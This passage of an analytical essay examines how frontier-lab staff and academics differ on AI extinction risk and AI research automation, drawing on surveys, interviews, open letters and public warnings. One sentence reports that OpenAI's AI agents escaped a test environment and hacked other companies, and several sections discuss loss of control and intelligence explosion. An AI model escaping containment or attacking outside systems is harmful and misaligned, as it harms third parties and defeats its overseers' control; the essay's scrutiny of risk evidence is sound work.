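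Field's survey included an experiment, which can separate these explanations in a way that a correlation can't. Each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three were warnings: an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, an essay by the technologist Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention AGI or extinction.

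On average, people became slightly more concerned after reading the passages, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the WIRED article. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Some objected strongly to what they had read, and one dismissed it as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

This result seems to count against the idea that scepticism comes mainly from unfamiliarity with the arguments. If it did, a good explanation should have helped at least a little. Field takes the result as a sign that the two worldviews are robust and that people may become defensive when someone challenges their views.

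The experiment was too small to settle the question, though. Only 87 people remained at that stage, so each passage had about 22 readers. If individual changes of opinion typically varied by around 0.7 points, the survey could reliably have detected only differences of about 0.6 points or more between two passages. It could have missed a real effect of half a point, which is nearly a third of the gap between safety researchers and academics on whether the risks are overstated. Participants also read for less than five minutes, while a safety researcher may have spent years on the subject.

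A longer presentation did change people's minds, at least immediately afterwards. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a public talk by Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, Kestin put counterarguments to Soares, and the audience asked questions. The event lasted about an hour, and 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar both before and after it.

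| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as expected if learning the arguments raises concern. The self-described experts' estimates didn't rise, perhaps because they already knew the arguments, but only two experts changed their answers, which is too few to show a trend. Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave no higher estimates than newcomers did. This seems to contradict the link between familiarity and concern in the other surveys, but a newcomer who spends an evening at a talk with that title is probably already worried, so the audience may have included few people who were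 both unfamiliar with the subject and unworried about it.

The Harvard results provide little evidence about how a sceptical machine learning researcher would react. Most of the audience worked outside academia or had retired, and their median estimate was already in the 40–60% range before Soares spoke. They answered the second survey immediately after hearing a persuasive speaker, which may have made some feel they ought to report more concern. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and they didn't check whether the change lasted.

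The two explanations can both be true. Someone who is mildly worried might read a book about AI risk, become more worried, and apply for a safety fellowship, while a colleague finds the first chapter silly and stops reading. The first person ends up better informed and more concerned, but that doesn't show that the colleague would have agreed after finishing the book.

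## Interviews with frontier-lab and academic researchers

Neither Field's survey nor the larger ones had a separate category for frontier-lab employees. Interviewers can approach lab researchers directly and ask them to explain their answers, so interviews are a better way to find out how and why lab researchers and academics disagree.

The most detailed study is a set of 25 interviews by Field and colleagues. They asked about automating AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI developers, and about a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds successively better AI until people are no longer needed in the process.

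### Who took part

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed (14%) for 40 to 60 minutes each in August or September 2025. They found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and contacts made at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study.

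The seven current and four former frontier-lab employees were all research scientists. The nine academics were three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students, so any difference between the labs and academia could partly reflect seniority. The other five interviewees were two scientists at other big technology companies, a startup founder and two nonprofit researchers.

Field alone read the transcripts for recurring themes, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same ones. The team used Claude to sort participants into categories, such as those who saw a clear path and those who saw major obstacles, giving it one anonymised transcript at a time. The published example prompt also included the participant's type of employer. This could have biased Claude towards classifying ambiguous answers from lab researchers as confident about progress, which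 would exaggerate the difference that the study reports.

### A clear path or major obstacles

The groups differed most clearly on whether a continuous path already leads to automated AI research or whether large obstacles stand in the way.

| Group | Interviewed | Gave a clear enough answer | Typical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current frontier-lab staff | 7 | 6 | Mostly a clear path |
| Former frontier-lab staff | 4 | 4 | Mixed |
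| Academics | 9 | 7 | Varied, with several seeing major obstacles |
| Other industry and nonprofits | 5 | 5 | Mostly major obstacles |

Field and colleagues show individual answers only as dots on a chart and don't state in the text how many people in each group gave each answer. The groups are also small enough that chance could produce a sizeable difference between them. For example, if five of the six lab researchers and three of the seven academics had seen a clear path, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

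Some interviewees outside the labs also expected scaling trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Field (2026) writes in the essay *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that 12 of the 21 interviewees with a clear view expected this. Only seven interviewees were current lab researchers, so at least five of the 12 came from elsewhere. One was probably Participant 13, a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

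The groups disagreed less about whether automation would matter. Twenty of the 25 participants named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of those who expressed little concern were academics, but at least four of the nine academics must have been among the 20, since only five participants were not.

Participants expressed doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews, so at least 11 of the 25 must have had such doubts while also rating automated research as a top risk. Eighteen participants thought that automated research would make other AI risks worse, and 17 feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Both could happen without explosive growth, which helps explain why participants could doubt it and still be worried. Participant 6, who worked at a frontier lab, expected the change to be gradual, but even gradual change could be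 too fast for a regulator that takes three years to write a rule.

### Having ideas and carrying them out

Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Participant 17, a doctoral student, thought that language models could suggest simple ideas but not ones that would change the direction of a field. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ones in advance. The student argued that models tend to learn what is typical of their training data and miss the exceptions.

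Two participants thought judging ideas was a bigger problem than producing them. A model can quickly generate a thousand hypotheses, but someone has to decide which ones deserve a week of computing time. Participant 1, a frontier-lab researcher, asked whether a model could rank its own answers, and said that until recently models couldn't. Once they can do this well enough, progress will no longer have to wait for people to judge ideas. Participant 21, at another big technology company, was more doubtful, but said an intelligence explosion would seem closer if models got better at evaluating research ideas in unfamiliar areas. The two had much the same ability in mind and seem to have disagreed mainly about how close it was.

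A person's belief in major obstacles is also a poor guide to their timeline. Participant 17 doubted that language models would have groundbreaking ideas, but expected that within one or two years AI systems would find much more efficient ways to do pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a language model.

The same distinction came up a year earlier in Owen's interviews with eight researchers about their daily work (*Automation of AI R&D*, 2024). Three worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one was at a startup. Six stressed that choosing the right idea was vital, but their descriptions suggested that it took little time compared with coding and debugging. All eight expected AI's main effect over the next five years to be on engineering tasks.

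The interviewees disagreed about how much AI would affect their research. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, which could automate half or more of their current work. Four expected better assistants that would fully automate few tasks. The other two expected only a modest effect, and one interviewee called a 20–50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper limit. Owen doesn't report these outlooks by workplace, and comparing three lab researchers with two students would show very little.

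Participants disagreed partly about how much time the same AI ability would save them. Owen described a test in which an AI system must change one component of an existing model, retrain it and report the results. In a shorter account, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), one participant estimated that a system able to do this would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". The two could therefore agree on when AI will pass the test but give very different dates for the automation of their own jobs.

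A little over two years into Owen's five-year period, the two most optimistic interviewees look closest to being right. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that an earlier OpenAI figure, 3.1 workdays, measured how much work the company gave to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace, because people still decided what needed doing.

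Lab researchers' forecasts of task length have also held up well. Participant 1 planned on the assumption that the length of task AI can complete would double every four months, based on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Participant 1 guessed that five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours. That implies a starting point of about an hour and a quarter, and five or six hours by May 2026. That month, *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, put the actual figure at about 12 hours.

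This progress is mostly in carrying out research, which the sceptics had also expected to be easier than coming up with ideas. There is some evidence on ideas too, since the OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture had to find an original argument. But mathematicians can check a proof as soon as they have it, and Participant 17's doubts were about ideas whose value nobody can confirm in advance.

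*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop whose participants reached no consensus on whether automated research would make progress accelerate or level off. They started from such different assumptions that new data might not settle the question. For example, if AI agents wrote all of a lab's code and progress sped up only slightly, a sceptic could conclude that ideas were the bottleneck, while an optimist could reply that the agents would soon supply ideas too.

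### How far computing power limits progress

The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues also disagreed about physical limits. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible constraint, and five mentioned data. Some thought companies could overcome a shortage of computing power through engineering, while others thought the shortage might prevent explosive growth.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with five spent thinking and coding and five spent waiting for experiments to run. If AI did all the thinking and coding instantly, the project would still take five weeks, so it would go only twice as fast. To go 20 times as fast, it would have to finish in half a week, which would require far fewer or much smaller experiments.

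Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024 for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025). They asked each person to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a human. The company would have 900 times as much mental labour, while computing power for experiments kept growing at its recent rate.

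| Researcher | Overall progress compared with the normal pace | Gain from running experiments at a smaller scale where possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times as fast | 5% |
| 2 | About 3 times | More than from eliminating all bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 15–20% |

The middle column contains ranges because most of the researchers answered for more than one period. Researcher 4, for example, thought three years' worth of progress would take less than four months, but ten years' worth would take three or four years. Researcher 5 instead expected the speed-up to grow over the longer period.

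All five researchers had worked at leading AI companies, but their highest estimate was 13 times their lowest. Even the highest estimate was far below 900, because most of them thought running experiments would remain the main constraint. Their opinions on small experiments explain some of the spread. Researcher 3 thought well-chosen small experiments could speed up the experimental work tenfold, while Researcher 1 expected almost no gain. One interviewee pointed out that some methods only work at large scale. For instance, training with human feedback works on GPT-3 but might not have improved the smaller GPT-2. Opinions on small experiments can't explain the whole spread, because Researcher 5 expected little from them and still gave a high overall estimate.

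Forethought found the five interviewees through its authors' professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Their estimates varied widely even within this narrow group, which is a good reason not to treat "lab researchers" as having a single forecast. The study included no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether lab researchers' typical forecast differs from that of academics.

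### Workplace culture

Frontier-lab staff and academics described very different reactions to talk of an intelligence explosion. All the lab participants in the study by Field and colleagues said they regularly discussed automated research at work. Participant 6 was impressed that company leaders raised concerns themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Participant 7 said that even colleagues who didn't believe in AGI joined these discussions.

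Academics described a more sceptical environment, shaped by decades of failed predictions about AI and by a review system that rewards criticism. Participant 13, a professor, said that people who don't criticise an idea come across as not knowing enough. Participant 18, a doctoral student, said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participant 17 doubted that most AI researchers thought about it at all.

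Some of these interviewees were describing a workplace other than their own. Participant 7, who said academics fear losing funding if they discuss such scenarios, worked at a frontier lab. Participant 13 knew academia first-hand, but was also the professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. People who disagree with their colleagues are well placed to notice pressure to conform, but they may also overestimate it. The pressure can't have been overwhelming, since a leading machine learning conference accepted a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026.

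Participants also generally said that their colleagues shared their views on the risk. If these reports were reliable, the 25 interviews would be much more informative, but researchers can misjudge what their colleagues think. For example, the NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 greatly overestimated their peers' confidence in scaling.

Discussion at the labs is open, but some opinions may be less welcome than others. The journalist Jasmine Sun has held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with frontier-lab researchers about their general views on AI, and described them to Qureshi in a podcast recorded in June 2026. Sun said that "doomer" had become a low-status label in Silicon Valley for people who want to slow down or regulate AI, and that this could discourage young people from working on safety. But she thought technical safety research was better protected, partly because prominent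 AI scientists had spoken up about the dangers. A lab researcher may therefore find it harder to argue that the company should slow down than to talk about an intelligence explosion at lunch.

Sun also asked the researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all of them said they had no idea, and many expected few jobs to be left for young people. Sun described a near-consensus in the industry, even among people who disagreed about politics and AI's longer-term effects, that AI would displace many workers within a few years. These conversations weren't a formal study, and outsiders can't check the notes, but they suggest that lab staff worry about more than the extreme scenarios researchers usually ask them about.

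Workplace culture may also differ between countries, though the evidence is thin. Participant 12, a professor at a Chinese university, told Field and colleagues that people in China considered an intelligence explosion unlikely or far off, and that Chinese AI companies focused on making money from applications. Participants with European experience reported similar scepticism. But AI Impacts respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner than other respondents did. Both findings could be true, because HLMI could arrive early without an intelligence explosion, and many people who studied in Asia now work elsewhere.

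### How recruitment could shape the answers

Twenty of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed ranked automated research among the top risks, but this doesn't mean that 80% of AI researchers would agree. Field and colleagues looked for people who had thought about the subject, and they asked about risk only after a long discussion of how automation might happen. Gates's sample was mostly random, so it is more likely to represent a wider group.

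Recruitment could have distorted the comparison between labs and academia in either direction. Academics who write papers on recursive self-improvement probably take it more seriously than most of their colleagues do. If so, the gap between typical lab researchers and typical academics could be wider than it was among the interviewees.

Recruiting through MATS could have had the opposite effect. The programme connects new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, according to its page on Field's study, so lab employees in its network are probably more likely than their colleagues to have read and discussed arguments about an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues don't say how each participant was recruited. If five of the ten network recruits worked at frontier labs, they would make up most of the current lab group, and some of the apparent difference between labs and academia would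 be a difference between people inside and outside the AI safety community.

Field and colleagues tried to limit this problem by asking participants to recommend people who might disagree with them and by deliberately including contrarians. This makes it less likely that they missed an important argument, but it doesn't make the numbers more representative, because adding contrarians doesn't bring the sample any closer to a random one.

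The counts also depend on how the team interpreted long conversations. Field and colleagues write in the abstract that 17 of the 25 participants expected AI systems with advanced research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies' or governments' internal use. In the detailed results, ten people expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release and six gave mixed answers. Adding all the mixed answers to the ten still gives only 16. They also write in the abstract that almost all participants favoured measures to make AI development more transparent, while in the results they mention five who clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits on what AI may do. A person can support transparency without preferring it to limits, but readers would get very different impressions from each figure alone.

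Interviews are much better than questionnaires at finding out what people mean and which opinions they rarely publish. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with safety experts, notes that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. It reports more opposition than expected to the field's standard views, including the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. A questionnaire can miss this kind of disagreement if its writer doesn't know to ask about it.

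The distinctions that interviewees drew could improve the next large survey. Its organisers could replace the single question of when AI will automate AI research with three: when AI will carry out a well-specified experiment, when it will choose which experiments are worth running, and how much faster progress would then be. If they also counted frontier-lab staff separately, they would see on which of these questions lab staff and academics disagree.

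## Open letters and public warnings from lab employees

Only a few dozen frontier-lab researchers have explained their views in interviews. Far more lab employees have signed open letters or posted warnings on social media. The conference surveys mostly miss these people, so their statements are valuable. But the people who sign or post are self-selected, so even a letter with a thousand signatures doesn't show what everyone else at the same companies thinks.

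### Letters before 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did prominent academics such as Yoshua Bengio. People with very different forecasts could agree on that sentence, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may still want governments to work on reducing it.

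A year later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI's dangers. They asked companies to drop agreements that stopped staff from criticising them and to let employees report concerns anonymously. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. At least three of the named signatories (Neel Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler) signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, as did the chief executive of Anthropic.

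### The July 2026 statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, asks only that the US government back international work on ways to control how fast automated AI development advances. It does not ask any company to slow down now. It argues that society may one day need more time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together. It gives no probability of catastrophe and no date for AGI.

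The statement came a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, so some people may have signed in reaction to that news.

A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the day of publication already has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 are anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
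| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 signatories by 2 August. So many names appeared on the first day that the organisers had probably circulated the text privately beforehand, and the counts for each company may partly reflect who received it. Nearly half of the signatories worked at Anthropic, so "frontier-lab employees" in reports about the statement refers to Anthropic staff more than to those of any other company. xAI, which Field and colleagues count as a frontier lab, accounts for at most 18 signatories.

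The list is good evidence that concern extends beyond safety teams. The chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman) signed, as did Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. At least eight people whose job titles or comments show that they work on pre-training also signed. One of them, Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, wrote that AI models were doing more of the team's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society".

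The list can't show whether capabilities researchers were as likely to sign as safety researchers, because most signatories gave either no job title or a general one such as "member of technical staff". The signatories also include recruiters, sales staff and a lawyer.

#### What the signatories meant

Seventy of the 1,134 signatories added public comments, which range from mild caution to near panic. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, warned that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called the signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because of worries about how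 governments might use such powerful technology.

Others wanted much more than the statement requests. David Clyde, who works on pre-training at OpenAI, was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build systems smarter than humans without knowing how to control them.

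Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. That fits the text, but not Clyde's or Carroll's comments. The more than one thousand signatures don't represent a single position, since Hadfield was not voting for a slowdown and Clyde was not making a routine request for policy research.

#### The people who didn't sign

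Calculating the share of each company's staff that signed requires its headcount in late July 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't regularly publish theirs. With a hypothetical headcount of 3,000 at each company, Anthropic's 533 signatures would be 18% of staff and OpenAI's 330 would be 11%. With 5,000 at each, the shares would be 11% and 7%. The extra signatures from Anthropic could reflect more support, a bigger staff or better circulation of the text.

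The 191 signatures from Google represent less than 0.2% of its well over 100,000 employees, but most of those employees have nothing to do with frontier models. A more useful percentage isn't available because the list rarely separates Google DeepMind from the rest of the company.

Even an accurate share would only show the minimum level of support. Another 190 people signed in the five days after publication, and most of them probably already agreed with the request when it was published. Some employees may not have heard about the statement, and others never sign petitions. People who want an immediate halt could find the request too weak, and those who share Krisciunas's doubts about governments could decline even if they are just as worried about AI. Nearly a quarter of the signatories hid their names, even though senior figures at their companies had signed openly, so others may have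 been too cautious to sign at all.

### The September 2026 warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pre-training researcher, announced on social media that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would be as responsible.

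Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he expected competitive pressure to result in cut corners. His accusation is therefore partly a prediction of how the companies will behave. He also told CNN that he was less afraid of what current models can do than of AI being used to make itself more intelligent.

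In the following weeks, several current and former lab staff publicly supported him or gave their own warnings. News reports often grouped their statements together, although the staff differed in what they predicted, over what period, and whether they were describing their own beliefs or other people's.

| Person | Role | Own estimate | Claim about other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Pre-training researcher, resigned from Anthropic | None in the resignation posts | People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade |
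| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade | "We" believe AI could kill all humans |
| Samuel Marks | Leads a safety team at Anthropic | None reported | AI developers believe it could cause extinction, and senior staff worry most |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist at Google DeepMind | At least 10% that AI leads to extinction, with no period reported | None reported |
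| Alex Turner | Former research scientist at Google DeepMind | None reported | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone |
| Paul Christiano | New member of the OpenAI nonprofit's board | 4% within a year and 15% within three years for an irreversible loss of control | Many researchers and leaders doubt that rapid self-improvement is safe |

Only three of the six gave a number, and all three are safety specialists. Of the six, only Coxon worked mainly on capabilities, so the September figures add little to the July list's evidence about concern outside safety teams.

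#### Comparing the three estimates

Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, but his own estimate runs to 2036 rather than to the end of the decade, which was about four years away. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 4% over four. But Hubinger's estimate was "greater than" 10%, and he may well expect the danger to change over time, so his post doesn't show how likely he thinks it is by 2030.

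Nanda's figure looks almost the same as Hubinger's, but The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, which carries a Reuters report, gives no end date for it. A 10% chance of extinction at any point in the future is a much milder forecast than a 10% chance by 2036. Nanda still called the 10% figure "ridiculously high".

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He thought that most people could die if humanity lost control of superintelligence, but he did not estimate how likely that was or give a probability of extinction. If half of such losses of control ended in extinction, his 15% would imply a 7.5% chance of extinction within three years. His figures also imply that the risk rises from 4% in the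 first year to an average of about 6% a year over the next two, if the first passes safely. Christiano described the numbers as a rough statement of his beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

Estimates of 10% or more were already common among conference authors in 2023. Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with the 2022 survey's median of 10% for extinction through loss of control. But that survey question had no time limit, while Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years, so his short timeframe is more unusual than his percentage.

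Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds that a 10% estimate inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. The same article quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That phrase could cover many outcomes in which nobody dies, so the figure doesn't belong with extinction estimates.

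#### Claims about colleagues

The most widely repeated statements were about what other people at the labs believe. Coxon wrote that some executives and senior researchers sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Anna Wang, who has worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called his concerns common among her peers. Several people at different companies gave similar descriptions, so these accounts are hard to dismiss as one person's misreading.

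These claims are also weaker than they sound. A person only has to give extinction some noticeable chance to believe that AI "could" kill everyone. At least half of the conference authors who answered AI Impacts' general question about extinction in 2023 put that chance at 5% or more, so most of them would probably agree that it could happen. Coxon could therefore be right about his colleagues even if they are no more worried than the average researcher at NeurIPS. The stronger part of his claim is that they think it could happen by 2030, but he did not indicate how likely they think that is.

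People can also misjudge their colleagues' views, as NLP researchers did over scaling. Hubinger and Marks both lead safety teams, so they probably hear more worry about loss of control than someone who manages data centres. Marks observed that senior employees are more concerned, whereas the AI Impacts survey found less concern among people who had been in their field for 20 years or more. However, seniority at a young company isn't the same as long experience, and Marks didn't say how many people he had in mind.

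The September warnings were not independent of the July statement either, since Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Nanda had all signed it. Turner had left Google DeepMind in June over a military contract, as he explains in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, rather than because of extinction risk. Counting the letter, Coxon's resignation and Turner's departure as three separate signs of growing fear of extinction would count some people twice and misread why Turner left.

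### Lab employees who are less worried or less certain

Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to Hubinger that he didn't know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but he thought there were many other ways for AI to go badly and that humanity would be lucky to avoid them all at the current pace. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes him as adding, "I'm honestly not sure".

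Fortune (2026) reports that Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, thought AI was moving too fast for anyone to predict accurately what comes next, and would say only that the odds of extinction were not zero. This is a reasonable objection to precise figures like 10%, but it doesn't imply that the danger is small, since someone who can't rule out a 1% chance may be equally unable to rule out 20%.

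Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025, told The Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that the idea of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argued that language models lack abilities that even a cat has, including lasting memory, some capacity to plan and an understanding of the physical world. Models have since become much more capable, particularly at long tasks that require planning, so that part of his case looks weaker now. His argument that more text and computing power won't be enough for human-level intelligence is closer to what most of the AAAI's survey respondents believed in 2025.

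Scientists who have worked for the same company can disagree about AI timelines. LeCun and Zhao have both held chief scientist roles at Meta, but Zhao wrote in July 2026 that frontier labs were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

Amodei accepted most of Coxon's diagnosis but not his decision to leave. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recounts that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree" and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far the race is purely a coordination problem, and that a company doing something very dangerous should simply slow down. These people disagree mainly about what a lab should do, which is weak evidence of how likely each of them thinks extinction is.

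Few current lab employees flatly and publicly denied the danger in the September debate, but that is poor evidence that few of them hold this view. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated has less reason to write about it, and might not want to contradict a chief executive who has just agreed with the warning.

### Who speaks, and under what pressure

A few posts are weak evidence of how common a view is within a lab. At a lab with 3,000 employees, 150 people could have written a post like Hubinger's if only 5% shared his view, and 2,400 could have if 80% did. Reporters quoted about a dozen employees in September, which is consistent with either figure.

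The people who speak out seem sincere. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there vested, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving. These examples count against the suspicion that the warnings are marketing, but these people's views may still not be representative of their colleagues' views.

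An employer's position can make it easier for employees to speak publicly. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. The day after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording and that pacing AI was in everyone's interest, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, so Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their own chief executive. The letter probably drew more signatures than one attacking the company would have, and some people may have signed partly because their managers did.

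People who have worked at labs can also face pressure to soften their warnings. When asked about his statement, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, including its terms against criticising the company. One commenter thought he had softened his language because he was becoming a director, while another found the statement unusually stark for him. Readers can't tell how he would have written it as an outsider.

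Other people sometimes choose which employees are heard. Nanda's estimate comes from a set of video testimonials that Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected for its frominside.ai project. An organisation that wants to alert the public has little reason to film employees who aren't alarmed. Journalists are freer to include them, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded increasingly frightened over several months of conversations. But reporters hear only from employees who are willing to talk to them, and Axios gives no total to compare with "dozens".

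An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff would avoid most of these problems. Anthropic has already surveyed its own employees about what AI will be able to do by 2030, so surveying lab staff is clearly feasible. If the labs asked their staff the AI Impacts question about extinction in this way, they could find out whether Hubinger's estimate is typical. It would be better for an outside organisation to run the survey, because employees may not trust their employer to keep their answers anonymous.

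### Lab leaders' timelines

In October 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"*. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

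On 25 November 2026, Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg uses the term for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Most people could not have discovered general relativity, so a system could qualify as Minimal AGI and still fail Hassabis's test.

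| Source | Milestone | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| OpenAI, as Christiano reports it | Ability to automate AI research fully | Possibly within 18 months |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Several months to several years |
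| Michael Tontchev, safety engineer at Meta, July 2026 | Superhuman AI | 3 to 10 years |

Legg's 50% date falls before the end of 2027, while Hassabis's range runs from late 2028 to late 2029. The two co-founders may not disagree, because Legg's milestone is easier and should come first. Hassabis also gave no probability, so his "two to three years" could be a 50% date or a date by which he is nearly certain the milestone will be reached.

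All of these dates are far earlier than 2047, the year by which the 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance of HLMI at 50%, but the gap greatly exaggerates the difference between lab leaders and other researchers. The lab leaders spoke three years after the survey. HLMI also requires machines to do physical work and to cost less than human labour, and none of the Google DeepMind definitions requires either. A fairer comparison would need conference authors to answer Legg's question in late 2026.

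The leaders' dates also don't reliably reflect what their staff expect. Tontchev's range for superhuman AI is seven years wide, and Christiano thought full automation of AI research could easily take from several months to several years. Both are much less certain than a headline such as "AGI by 2028" suggests.

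## Forecasting panels and the accuracy of each group

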